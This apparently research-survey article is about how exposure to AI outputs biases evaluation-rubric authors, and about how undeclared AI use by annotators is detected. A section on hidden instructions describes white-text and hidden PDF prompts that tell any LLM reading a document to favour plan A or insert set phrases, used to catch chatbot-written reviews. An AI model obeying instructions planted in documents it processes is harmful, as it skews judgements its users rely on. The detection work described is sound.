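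Meiklejohn and colleagues gave their rubric authors more AI material. Six researchers, each with over ten years' experience, wrote rubrics for 450 questions based on Reddit posts. They could consult official support pages, test the product, or start from a draft by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each question, they also had answers from two models drawn at random from a set of six: Grok 4, Qwen 3, GPT 5.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A second expert then checked the rubric, often making extensive changes, and the original author tried it on a random answer from the same set. The final comparison covered 18 models, including all six.

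The results do not show an advantage for every model in the set, which includes both the model with the fewest answers scoring below 65% (GPT 5.0) and the one with the most (Qwen 3). Grok 4 scored three points higher than the newer Grok 4.20, which was not in the set, but Qwen 3 scored 16 points lower than its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus. This pattern could arise if authors copied good points from Grok 4 and wrote criteria against Qwen 3's faults, or if the models really differed by that much. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations without blind rubrics for the same questions.

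The random draw could help measure this bias if the researchers recorded it. If the two answers always came from different models, the author had any given model's answer for about a third of the questions. Researchers could compare how Grok 4 did against the other models on the questions for which the author had its answer and on the remaining two thirds. The difference would estimate the effect of giving the author Grok 4's answer, although some authors may not have read the answers they received.

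### Staged unblinding in BusinessCaseBench

BusinessCaseBench uses staged unblinding to check existing rubrics. An automated pipeline using Gemini models had first turned instructors' case solutions into the scoring rubrics. Three annotators trained in grading business cases then worked through seven steps in a web interface. The results in the table come from ten assignments in which all three annotators judged the same model's answer to the same question.

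| Step | What the annotator does | What the interface newly shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides whether the question and the instructor's solution are usable | Nothing from the model under test or the automated grading | 100% usable |
| 2 | Writes a rubric with at least three criteria | Nothing | 10.7 criteria on average; two annotators' rubrics differed by 3.6 on average |
| 3 | Marks which of their own criteria a model's answer meets | The model's answer | Correlation of 0.54 between human and automated scores |
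| 4 | Rates the automated rubric | The automated rubric | 100% acceptable or mainly acceptable |
| 5 | Rates the automated grading | The judge model's score and reasoning | 96% acceptable or mainly acceptable |
| 6 | Compares the two rubrics | Both rubrics side by side | 96% strongly aligned, or different but valid |
| 7 | Compares the two scores | Both scores side by side | 74% preferred the automated score or found the two equivalent |

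Annotators write their criteria before they see the model's answer, so they cannot take criteria from it. They then grade the answer before they see the automated rubric, so the rubric cannot influence their grades. By step 4, they have their own standard to compare with the automated one.

However, the annotators' rubrics were not fully independent of the automated ones, because the annotators could read the instructor's solution throughout and the pipeline had built its rubric from the same solution. The two rubrics would therefore tend to agree even if the solution had left out something important.

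Some of the high percentages are also easy to achieve. In step 6, a pair of rubrics counts as a success if they differ but are both valid, although two valid rubrics can give the same answer very different scores. The scores agreed much less often than the ratings suggest. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* reports that human and automated scores were within ten percentage points in 40% of comparisons. Two human scores were that close in 46.7% of comparisons, so the automated grading agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, but neither figure is high. The three annotators' scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Automated scores averaged 6.4 points higher than human scores.

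If two blind authors can disagree so strongly, a difference between one blind rubric and one exposed rubric on a single task is weak evidence that exposure had an effect. A study measuring that effect would need many tasks or several authors per task.

The comparison of scores also mixes differences between rubrics with differences between judges, because the annotators applied their own criteria while a model applied the automated rubric. The builders could separate the two effects by asking each annotator to grade the answer again with the automated rubric.

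Using Gemini in the pipeline did not give Google's model an obvious advantage. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 81.6%, compared with 87.2% for GPT-5.4 and 88.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and judge models from all three companies ranked the three models in the same order. Gemini might have scored lower on rubrics written by people, but ten assignments with one answer each are too few to tell.

### What each safeguard prevents

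**Finishing the rubric before seeing any output** prevents the most direct form of bias. An author who has not read an answer cannot copy from it, correct it or relax a criterion to suit it. Software can enforce this order, as the BusinessCaseBench interface does. But an author can still paste the task into a chatbot, and the benchmark's builder may revise the rubric after the first scores come in.

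**Separating the author from the grader** guards against bias from AI outputs seen after the rubric is written. Shankar and colleagues found that people often change their criteria as they grade, but a grader who cannot edit the rubric cannot act on those changes. In ProfBench, the reviewer's approval already protects the rubric for the current task, so a separate grader would mainly protect the author's next rubric. Separation doesn't help if the author read AI answers while drafting the rubric, as in HelpBench.

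Hiding the systems' names makes it harder for an author to favor a particular company, although an author who uses a chatbot regularly may still recognize its style. It does little to prevent anchoring, because the author still reads the text. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who did not know a draft's source still favored the parser that had produced it.

**Showing authors output only from systems that will not be graded** prevents a ranked system's own answer from shaping the criteria. Authors can still reward traits shared by many models or by one model family, as the two sizes of GPT OSS illustrate. The protection also weakens as builders add new systems to a ranking, because one of them may be a successor to a model whose output the authors read.

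When rubric criteria come from documents older than the AI systems being graded, the source contains none of those systems' output. BusinessCaseBench's instructor solutions and the published reviews behind EvidenceAgentBench can meet this condition, but only if builders check the dates, because the writer of a recent solution may have used a chatbot. AI output can also enter both benchmarks when a model processes the document, since the model influences which points become criteria and how they are worded.

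Older documents have also had more time to enter training data, so a builder who uses them to reduce exposure may increase contamination. BusinessCaseBench searched several public training collections for copies of its materials and found none, but could not search the private data behind commercial models. Old sources can also be wrong by the time builders use them. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that menus and features on online platforms change quickly, so advice that was correct when they wrote a rubric may become obsolete.

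Freezing a version and logging changes prevents builders from quietly revising a rubric after they see the scores. A good log also gives the reason for each change. Anyone can check whether a platform has removed a menu, but readers should look more closely when a criterion was changed because the strongest model failed it. Freezing cannot remove the influence of AI output that the author read before the freeze.

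None of these safeguards prevents the bias that comes from choosing tasks because particular models fail them. Builders can reduce this bias by testing the tasks' difficulty on models they will not rank.

### Errors that nobody foresees

A rubric will miss some mistakes if its author hasn't seen the AI outputs. When a user asked how to hide their location from an abuser, one chatbot in the HelpBench tests suggested going to a shop in disguise because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". An expert who hadn't seen that advice would be unlikely to think of a criterion against it.

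Blind rubrics can also fail to separate two answers. In a RubricBench pair about drinking water, both answers met every criterion, so the judge model had to use a reason outside the rubric to choose between them. Rubrics that only list points to include can also miss false or unsupported statements outside the list, a limitation that BusinessCaseBench acknowledges in its own grading.

Still, blind authors can anticipate quite a lot. One RubricBench instruction mentioned 120,000 and 30 years and asked what the savings would be, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to notice the missing information and not to calculate with guessed figures. One of the two answers, which the rubric's authors had not seen, made this kind of mistake by assuming a rate of 3%.

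A small test in *RubricBench* supports the same conclusion. Two people used the blind human rubrics to choose the better answer in 100 pairs and were correct 92% of the time. With rubrics written by Gemini, they were correct 61% of the time. The test had no condition without a rubric, so their own judgement may account for some of the 92%. But the large difference suggests that the blind rubrics contained most of what people needed for these choices.

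Reading a few answers first would not solve the problem. The experts who wrote HelpBench's rubrics had two answers to each question, and Meiklejohn and colleagues still say the rubrics cannot cover every misconception. Two answers show only some of the mistakes that two systems make, and the final comparison included 18 systems with five answers each. A broader criterion may be more useful. For example, an expert could penalize any advice that increases the risk of meeting the abuser, which would cover the shopping trip even if no one had imagined the disguise.

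An expert cannot cover every error in advance. This is a reason to read outputs at some point, but the expert can do so after writing a rubric without seeing them.

### A two-stage procedure

The proposal below combines safeguards from these benchmarks and extends the two-stage workflow that Szymanski and colleagues recommend. It leaves the blind rubric unchanged but still lets experts learn from the outputs.

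1. An expert writes criteria and weights from the task and from documents older than the systems. A second expert reviews them, also without seeing AI output on the task.
2. The builder freezes this blind rubric and records the date.
3. The first expert reads the same number of answers from each of several systems, in random order and without names. The set should also include answers by people and by a system that the builder will not rank.
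4. The expert may add criteria but may not change the frozen ones. A tag on each addition identifies the answer or answers that prompted it and states whether it rewards a good point or corrects a fault. The expert also has to justify the addition from the task.
5. The second expert reviews the additions without seeing the answers, and asks whether each one would make sense for any answer to the task.
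6. The builder freezes the additions and publishes separate scores for the blind criteria and the additions, along with the combined score.

Suppose the blind criteria carry 80% of the total weight and the additions carry 20%:

| System | Blind criteria | Additions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 68% |

B leads overall only because of the added criteria. The combined scores alone would not show this, or which answers prompted the additions. If the tags show that most of the added criteria correct faults in A's answer, readers should be cautious about B's lead, because B's own faults may not have received the same attention. The lead is more credible if the expert found similar reasons for these criteria in answers from several systems, including B.

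HelpBench already shows the value of separate scores, though it divides criteria by subject. It adds the same delivery criteria to every rubric, based on previous research and on problems the researchers had noticed in chatbot answers. In one published example, these account for 13 of the 43 available points. Qwen 3 included 83% of the factual points that earn credit, which is typical of the models tested, but it showed 86% of the delivery faults, such as giving more information than the question needed. No other model showed more than 41%. Readers who think the delivery criteria are too strict can look at the factual results alone.

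If all the additions are penalties, the usual formula has no maximum score to divide by. Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this by giving an answer points for each fault it avoids. A builder could also publish the deductions separately, in points.

Reading an answer will sometimes show that a blind criterion is wrong. The builder should then correct it using evidence from outside the answer, such as the text of a law, rather than keep it in the combined score just because it was written first. The builder should also keep the old wording and its scores in the log, so that readers can see how much the correction changed the ranking.

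The main drawback is the extra expert time. ProfBench authors already spend 10 to 20 hours on a task, and reading a varied set of long reports would add several more. Judges would also have more criteria to check. The builder has to choose the headline score before seeing any results, or they might be tempted to pick the more convenient ranking. Experts who know they can add criteria later may also put less effort into the blind rubric, although a reviewer can send back a thin one.

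Habits that the systems share can also still bias the second stage. If every AI answer opens with a summary, an expert may add a criterion for an opening summary, and the tag will correctly show that the criterion came from several systems. Answers written by people give the expert a chance to notice that a good answer can start differently.

Experts may not have followed the procedure that a benchmark's paper describes. An interface can record that it displayed answers only after the author saved the rubric, but not whether the author had a chatbot open in another tab. A ban on using chatbots, such as ProfBench's, depends on the experts' honesty because the builders cannot watch them, and some annotators on other projects have broken such rules.

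## Reports of undeclared AI use by annotators, and how it is found

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI. OpenAI relies on these contractors for human judgement to improve its models. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors from various projects. Such projects can have more than 10,000 workers. On one OpenAI project, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies for traits such as flattery.

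One of the documents bars people who review other contractors' work from using AI to check it or write comments, including Grammarly and AI translation. It also bars AI-text detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work finished very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern and keep their reasons for suspicion to themselves, so that contractors don't learn what to hide.

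Two of the three contractors said people had lost work for using AI, and one called it "the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three had worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts are good evidence that companies enforce the ban, but they don't show how many people broke it or how often reviewers accuse someone wrongly.

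The tasks Cox describes don't include rubric writing, so the dismissals don't show that any rubric author used AI. But Mercor does hire people to write rubrics. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Mercor required her to install monitoring software. If someone on such a project took the ideal answer from a chatbot, their criteria would come from AI output even if they wrote every criterion themselves.

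### An annotator in a research pilot

For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the original model. In an early pilot, they found an annotator using an LLM. The researchers then warned annotators that they would easily notice such use and would have to remove the annotations, and told the company supplying the annotators to enforce a strict ban.

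They also hid instructions in white text in the task document. One was to include the phrase "light-weight to create" in the written justification. Others were for any LLM reading the document to prefer plan A to plan B, or to sometimes give a rubric item the lowest rating.

These experts rated the importance of rubric items that a language model had extracted from published papers, and checked whether the plans met them. They didn't write the items, but the case still matters for rubrics because their ratings were the main evidence that the items were good. They rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan. If annotators had left the ratings to a chatbot, one model's criteria would have been checked only by another model.

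### How common is it?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave an early estimate of undeclared AI use in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes a follow-up on Prolific, a similar platform for research.

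The most relevant recent data on experts come from peer review at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 17,000 reviewers, some of whom had agreed to a policy that banned all LLM use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports what reviewers admitted in an anonymous survey, and *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues, 2026) reports how many the organizers caught through hidden instructions.

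| Group | Rule on LLMs | Method | Estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, 2023 | None stated | Text classifier | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Prolific workers, first study | None stated | Text classifier | 33–35% of 161 summaries |
| Prolific workers, second study | None stated | Text classifier | 27.6% |
| Prolific workers, second study | Direct request not to use them; source text shown as an image | Text classifier | 15.9% |
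| ICML reviewers, 2026 | Banned | Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers under the ban |
| ICML reviewers, 2026 | Banned | Hidden instructions | 506 reviewers; about 1% of all reviews |

The two ICML figures are far apart. Even if only half of the reviewers had been under the ban, 506 would be about 6% of that half. One reason for the gap is that the survey counted any use, while the trap mainly caught people who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted its reply into their review. The survey had 1,486 responses across both policies, and the respondents may not be typical.

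Self-reports can also undercount LLM use. In the second Prolific study, 31 workers showed strong signs of using an LLM, but only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 workers admitted using one, although they showed none of those signs and the classifier had not flagged them.

ICML's organizers rejected 497 papers because the reviewer responsible for each submission had broken the ban on AI use. The case shows that expertise and a serious penalty don't guarantee compliance, though rubric authors may behave differently from reviewers, who work for a conference rather than an hourly wage.

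Allowing AI help doesn't necessarily distort judgements. ICML randomly assigned some reviewers to either a ban on LLM use or a policy that allowed limited use, and Dudík found almost no difference in paper scores or final decisions. However, many people broke the rules under both policies, which would hide some of any difference. AI help could also influence a rubric author's choice of criteria more easily than a reviewer's scores.

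Bans can also lower the quality of the work. When researchers directly asked workers on Prolific not to use an LLM, the workers' summaries kept 5.8% fewer of the important keywords.

### Hidden instructions

A hidden instruction reveals AI use when someone gives the whole document to a chatbot and copies the reply. For each ICML paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling an LLM to use both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden instruction.

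This makes false accusations rare, but AI use can easily escape detection. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in the organizers' tests, but not always. A reviewer could also find the instruction or delete the phrases from the reply. The method was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

The traps that Goel and colleagues used provide weaker evidence. An expert might write "light-weight to create" without help, and the instruction to use that phrase was not addressed to LLMs, so a person whose software revealed the white text could follow it in good faith. Following the instruction to prefer plan A is weak evidence on a single task, because an honest expert may also prefer A. That instruction can also bias the data toward A if an annotator's LLM use goes unnoticed. Shuffling which model's plan appears as A would prevent this bias from favoring one model.

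Hidden text can mislead honest people in other ways. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, used hidden text in 2026. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the hidden instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document. He at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put them there. Auer objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported that effort.

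### Activity logs

Activity logs record how people produce a text, including what they type, when they paste, and how long they take. Pasting can suggest AI use but doesn't prove it, because people also paste from other sources. In a study by Veselovsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers pasted text into 41 of 46 summaries, but the researchers' classifier, set to a strict threshold, attributed only 15 of those 41 to an LLM. Many workers had pasted passages from the abstract they were summarizing. Pasting was a stronger sign of LLM use when the summary shared little text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of the 13 summaries in that group.

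A rubric author may paste text for innocent reasons, such as drafting in a word processor first or copying the wording of a law. Conversely, someone who reads a chatbot's reply on a phone and retypes it leaves no pasting in the log.

Speed is also an unreliable sign of LLM use. Prolific workers who admitted using an LLM finished in about 22% less time, but an experienced lawyer may also write a good rubric quickly, and someone who edits a chatbot's reply may take as long as someone who works alone. Blocking paste discourages LLM use but removes one of the best signs of it, according to *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*.

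### AI-text detectors and short criteria

A detector estimates from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Veselovsky and colleagues tried GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, on ten summaries written by ChatGPT, and it identified six. They therefore trained their own classifier on summaries of the same abstracts, 128 written by people before ChatGPT existed and 320 written by ChatGPT. The classifier was 99% accurate on new summaries and 97% accurate on summaries of abstracts it had not seen. These tests date from 2023, and both detectors and chatbots have changed since.

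Even when a classifier is highly accurate in a test, its results on real work remain uncertain. The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries when the threshold was a probability above 50% that the summary came from an LLM, and 15 when the threshold was 98%. That range may be acceptable to a researcher estimating how common LLM use is, but the choice of threshold determines whether six workers face an accusation.

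Criteria are much harder to classify than summaries because they are so short. "States the legal deadline for returning a deposit", for example, has only eight words. A detector combines many small clues, and a short text contains few of them. Suppose the clues in 100 words raise the odds of AI authorship by a factor of 1,000, with each word contributing equally and independently. Ten words would then raise the odds by a factor of only about 2, the tenth root of 1,000. Real clues are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the evidence shrinks as the text gets shorter.

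The form of a criterion removes even more clues. Builders ask for short, checkable statements that often begin with "States" or "Explains", so a lawyer and a chatbot could easily write the same sentence about the deposit deadline. A detector could read all of a task's criteria together, about 18 on average in PRBench. That helps if a chatbot wrote the whole rubric, but less if the author took three criteria from a chatbot and wrote the other fifteen alone.

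A custom classifier would also need suitable training data. Veselovsky and colleagues had old human-written summaries of the abstracts they were using, but a benchmark with new tasks has no rubrics written before chatbots. The builder could commission human-written rubrics under supervision, but this would be expensive.

### Written justifications

Written justifications let a reviewer examine an annotator's reasons as well as the scores or criteria. Goel and colleagues asked annotators to explain their overall scores, and ProfBench asks its rubric authors to justify every criterion. A justification that misdescribes the task, or defends a point the rubric doesn't contain, may reveal that the author didn't do the work. Justifications also provide more text to run through a detector, and a hidden phrase can appear in them without altering the rubric.

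Asking authors to justify their criteria may not reveal AI use, because a chatbot can write the justification too, and may write a better one than a tired expert. An honest author can also look suspicious if they give a brief, generic reason for a criterion that seems obvious to them. Repetitive wording is especially weak evidence, because someone who has to justify 40 criteria will probably repeat themselves.

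### An expert who writes in their own words

Suppose the expert writing the deposit rubric asks a chatbot about the tenant's problem, and the reply suggests photographing the flat. The expert closes the chatbot, thinks this is a good point, and types the criterion "Mentions photographs of the flat's condition".

All four methods are likely to miss an author who takes an idea from a chatbot, such as that photographs matter, and puts it in their own words. A hidden instruction may put an odd phrase in the chatbot's reply, but the author doesn't copy the phrase. The log shows typing at an ordinary speed, and the sentence given to a detector was written by a person. The author can also justify the idea sincerely, because they believe it and can explain why. Monitoring software might record the visit to the chatbot, but not if the author used a phone.

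The author may not have broken a rule. NeurIPS allowed reviewers to use chatbots for background research, and ResearchRubrics banned models only from writing or suggesting criteria. An author who read the chatbot's reply for background might not realize that the idea came from it. The author might also have thought of photographs without the chatbot, so even full disclosure wouldn't show whether the reply changed the rubric.

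A rubric could therefore pass all these checks even if the expert used AI to write it. Builders could have experts write in a supervised room without phones or chatbots. But experts often need to look up laws or guidelines, so builders would have to supply those documents. Some experts would also refuse to work under those conditions.

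## Testing a finished rubric for bias

An author's exposure to AI output can affect a rubric's scores even if it leaves no trace in the wording. A benchmark builder can look for this effect by comparing the finished rubric with criteria or answers that the exposure could not have influenced. Unlike a search for AI-written text, this comparison can work even when the author has put a chatbot's idea into their own words. Researchers have published some of the tests described here, mostly for other purposes. The rest are proposals based on known methods.

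### Rewriting a sample of rubrics blind

The most direct test would compare the original rubrics with new ones written by experts who have seen no AI output on the tasks. No benchmark appears to have published such a test. The builder would draw a random sample of tasks and have two experts separately write a rubric for each, working from the task alone and without a chatbot. They would follow the same instructions and review process as the original authors. One judge would then grade every system's saved answers on the original rubric and both new ones.

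Suppose the original authors read answers from one system and not from another, and the average scores look like this:

| System | Original rubrics | Blind rubrics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 71 | 62 | +9 |
| Unseen | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| Lead of the seen system | 11 | 4 | +7 |

The new experts may be slightly stricter, which would explain why both systems score lower on their rubrics. Subtracting one system's change in score from the other's removes anything that affects both equally. The remaining 7 points estimate the differential exposure effect, which is the change in the seen system's lead.

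Often nobody knows which system the authors saw. The builder can then compare each system's change with the average change of the others, but among 20 systems one or two will probably stand out by chance. To guard against this, the builder can use half of the tasks to identify a system the authors may have seen and the other half to measure the effect. It may also be that only some authors read the system's answers. If a third of them did, an average effect of 7 points corresponds to about 21 points on the tasks those authors wrote.

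### Why each task needs two blind authors

Experts write different rubrics even without reading any AI answers, as the BusinessCaseBench annotators did, so a gap between the original rubric and one blind rubric may be unrelated to exposure. Comparing the blind rubric with a second blind rubric shows how large a gap arises without exposure.

Over many tasks, ordinary disagreement mostly averages out of the 7 points. The second author matters more when exposure helps a system on some tasks and hurts it on others, because the average then hides much of the effect. Suppose the seen system's lead typically differs by 20 points between the two blind rubrics for a task, and by 25 points between the original rubric and a blind one. (Here "typically" means the square root of the average squared difference.) When the causes are independent, their squares add up, so ordinary disagreement leaves this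 much unexplained:

$$\sqrt{25^2-20^2}=15 \text{ points}$$

Exposure would then move the lead up or down by about 15 points on a typical task, even though the average change is only 7. This calculation assumes that the original authors would disagree with each other as much as the blind authors do, and that the two groups differ only in what they had read. The second assumption is weaker because the original authors may have worked a year earlier, for different pay.

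The builder also needs to know how far the 7 points depend on the particular tasks in the sample. A standard way to estimate this is the bootstrap. A program draws 100 tasks at random, with replacement, from the sample of 100, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the scores for a task together and recalculates the difference. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) used this method on 105 health questions in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*.

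With the invented figures above, a sample of 100 tasks would give an interval of roughly 3 to 11 points. A sample of 25 would give about −2 to 16, which is too wide to rule out chance. The program should draw tasks rather than single criteria, because all the criteria for a task come from the same author and may share influences. If some experts wrote several rubrics, it should draw experts and include all their tasks.

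An interval that excludes zero doesn't show that the original rubrics are worse, because their authors may have learned something from the answers that the blind authors missed. The builder can check this by asking other experts to assess the criteria without telling them where each one came from. *ConRub-Med* (2026) used this kind of blind assessment to compare two ways of generating rubrics. The researchers matched the two sets of criteria by question and size, and two medical experts labeled 272 criteria without knowing which method had produced each one. Both experts found one method's criteria more clinically relevant.

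A builder could mix the criteria that appear only in the original rubrics with those that appear only in the blind ones, then have the experts accept or reject each criterion. If the experts reject the original rubrics' criteria more often than the blind rubrics' criteria, copying becomes a more likely explanation. If they accept the original rubrics' criteria, those criteria may be valid but still one-sided, because nobody searched the unseen system's answers for equally good points.

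### Rescoring without the later criteria

If a log shows which criteria an author added after reading AI output, the builder can remove them and recalculate the scores. This requires no new grading, because the judge has already given a verdict on every criterion. Using this calculation to measure the effect of seeing AI output is a proposal, but *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used it for another purpose. That study graded Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on HealthBench criteria. It then repeated the analysis without the criteria about seeking or referring to care, which it found by searching for phrases such as "see a doctor". It removed these criteria from both the points earned and the points available. Removing them only from the points earned would have penalized every answer that met them.

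In the copying case of the worked model, rescoring removes the three added criteria and restores the tie at 6 of 10. It would undo the relaxed deadline criterion only if the builder had kept the old wording and regraded the answers with it. It can't restore a criterion that the author never wrote. Rescoring also removes valid corrections, so neither score is automatically right.

*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 11 search systems from six families, using four datasets. For each family in turn, the researchers took the documents that only its systems had found and counted them as irrelevant. On a collection of COVID-19 research, this lowered one system's score by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems, but on a set of general questions it reversed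 none. The size of the bias depended heavily on the dataset, so a builder can't assume that an estimate from one benchmark applies to another.

It also matters whether a test removes the contribution of one system or of a group of related systems. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), which describes an evaluation of search across languages, the organizers first removed the contribution of one submission at a time, then of all a team's submissions together, because a team's systems tend to resemble each other. They considered the second, stricter test more adequate, and concluded that the rankings were still stable enough to evaluate future systems fairly. A rubric builder could likewise remove the criteria prompted by any model in a family. Removing only those prompted by GPT OSS 20B would not be enough if GPT OSS 120B would have prompted the same ones.

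### Checking which systems meet each criterion

Another proposed check, which needs no log, is to compare how closely each criterion fits the seen answer with how closely it fits other systems' answers. A criterion that the seen system meets and nearly every other system fails deserves a closer look. If the original answer is lost, the builder can generate several new ones with the same version of the model, although these will show only the model's regular habits.

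A system that meets more criteria may simply be better, however. Test designers deal with this problem using item response theory, which separates the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of each question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability $p_{mi}$ that system $m$ passes item $i$ depends on only two numbers:

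$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+\beta_i$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the system's overall performance and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. The study's own model adds a term for how well a particular system and item fit together. A criterion copied from one system's answer should have an unusually good fit with that system.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a related test for translated questions. Some languages are harder for models overall, so the test checks whether a question becomes harder or easier than that overall difference would predict, an effect called differential item functioning. The test needs "anchor" items to establish the overall difference, and the study uses the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages.

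For a rubric, blind criteria could serve as the anchors. Suppose the seen system meets 80% of them and the other systems meet 60%. If the other systems meet 30% of a group of original criteria, the Rasch model predicts that the seen system will meet about 53% of that group. If it meets 90%, its general quality doesn't explain the surplus. If it meets only 20%, the authors may have written those criteria to correct its mistakes.

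Using the original criteria as anchors is risky. If the authors copied from the seen system's outputs throughout the rubric, that system would score higher on all of it, and the calculation would count the bias as ability. Even with good anchors, a surplus may reflect a real strength. A system that is unusually good at tax law will do better than expected on tax criteria, so the builder should check whether it has the same advantage on blind criteria about tax.

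Published automated checks can also compare criteria with the task. For *PaperGym* (2026), a system for training models to write research plans, a language model marked whether each criterion could be inferred directly from the question. The study treats such criteria as a fault called leakage. A rubric builder looking for bias from seeing the outputs would instead examine the criteria that cannot be inferred from the question. Many of these will be legitimate, because experts are expected to supply knowledge that the question lacks.

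*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a finer check. Five simulated experts propose objectives from the instruction alone, then rate every criterion from 0 to 3 against each objective. This catches criteria that serve no objective or only a minor one. The method also rates decoys, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from neighboring subjects, to check that the ratings are meaningful. But simulated experts may share the habits of the AI answers. For example, if they also think good advice ends with next steps, they will not flag a criterion that requires next steps.

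### Human answers and later systems

The comparisons between AI systems cannot reveal a habit that all the systems share, as in the worked model's fourth case. A builder can look for such a habit by grading sound answers from people who worked without AI. This test is also a proposal.

A low score for a human answer is weak evidence by itself that a rubric is biased. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians wrote answers that averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A brief answer can be sound and still miss many criteria. Skalnes and colleagues also found that HealthBench's expert rubrics scored a physician's answer above a deliberately poor AI answer only about 60% of the time, with ties counted against the physician. The poor answers came from a model told to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question, and some of them may not have been very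 poor. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a physician's answer will score well on a sound rubric.

The builder can reduce the effect of length by asking the human writers for answers about as long and detailed as the AI ones. Other experts, who haven't seen the rubrics, should confirm that the answers are sound. The builder can then compare how much the human answers' scores change between the original and blind rubrics with how much the AI systems' scores change. Any general disadvantage from brevity affects scores on both rubrics, so it largely cancels out.

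Systems released after the rubric was frozen provide another comparison, because the rubric's authors cannot have read their output. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) reports this kind of test for search, using 58 systems from TREC-8, an earlier round of the TREC evaluations. These systems' results had not influenced which documents the assessors judged. Comparisons among them showed much the same trends as comparisons among systems that had influenced that choice, with no sign of a specific bias against the 58.

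Applying this to rubrics is a proposal and needs care. A newer system may score higher because it is better, so the builder should again compare how its score changes between the blind and original rubrics. The newer system may also have inherited habits from an older model whose outputs the authors read. If the benchmark's tasks and rubrics are public, the new system may have been trained on them, which would raise its score especially on the original rubrics and hide a bias against it. Private tasks avoid this problem.

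### Measuring how far two rubrics agree

A builder can also compare an original rubric with a blind one using two measures from *RubricBench*, recall and the hallucination rate. Recall is the share of the reference rubric's criteria that the other rubric matches. The hallucination rate is the share of the other rubric's criteria that match nothing in the reference. "Unmatched-item rate" is a better name for it, because an unmatched criterion can still be valid. Two criteria match only if they would accept or reject essentially the same answers, so "good quality" does not match "uses Markdown headings". A language model does the matching, and it agreed with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200 items. With human rubrics as the reference, five methods for generating rubrics had a recall of 26% to 54%, and 54% to 76% of their criteria were unmatched.

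These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline for how well two human rubrics match, which the two blind rubrics per task supply. If half the criteria in one blind rubric match nothing in the other, an unmatched-item rate of 55% for the original rubric is unremarkable. The builder should also use the same matching instructions throughout. Skalnes and colleagues found that a combined measure of overlap fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they changed the definition of a match from similar meaning to logical implication.

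*Interventional transfer*, which Skalnes and colleagues published in October 2026, compares what two rubrics do to a score instead of how they are worded. The method has four steps:

1. A judge grades an answer on both rubrics.
2. A language model edits the answer as little as possible so that it meets every criterion in the first rubric.
3. The judge grades the edited answer on the second rubric.
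4. The result is the net number of criteria on the second rubric that changed from failed to met, divided by the number that the original answer failed.

For example, if an answer fails four criteria on the second rubric before the edit and three after it, the transfer is 25%. The test can also run in reverse, with the model editing the answer to fail the first rubric.

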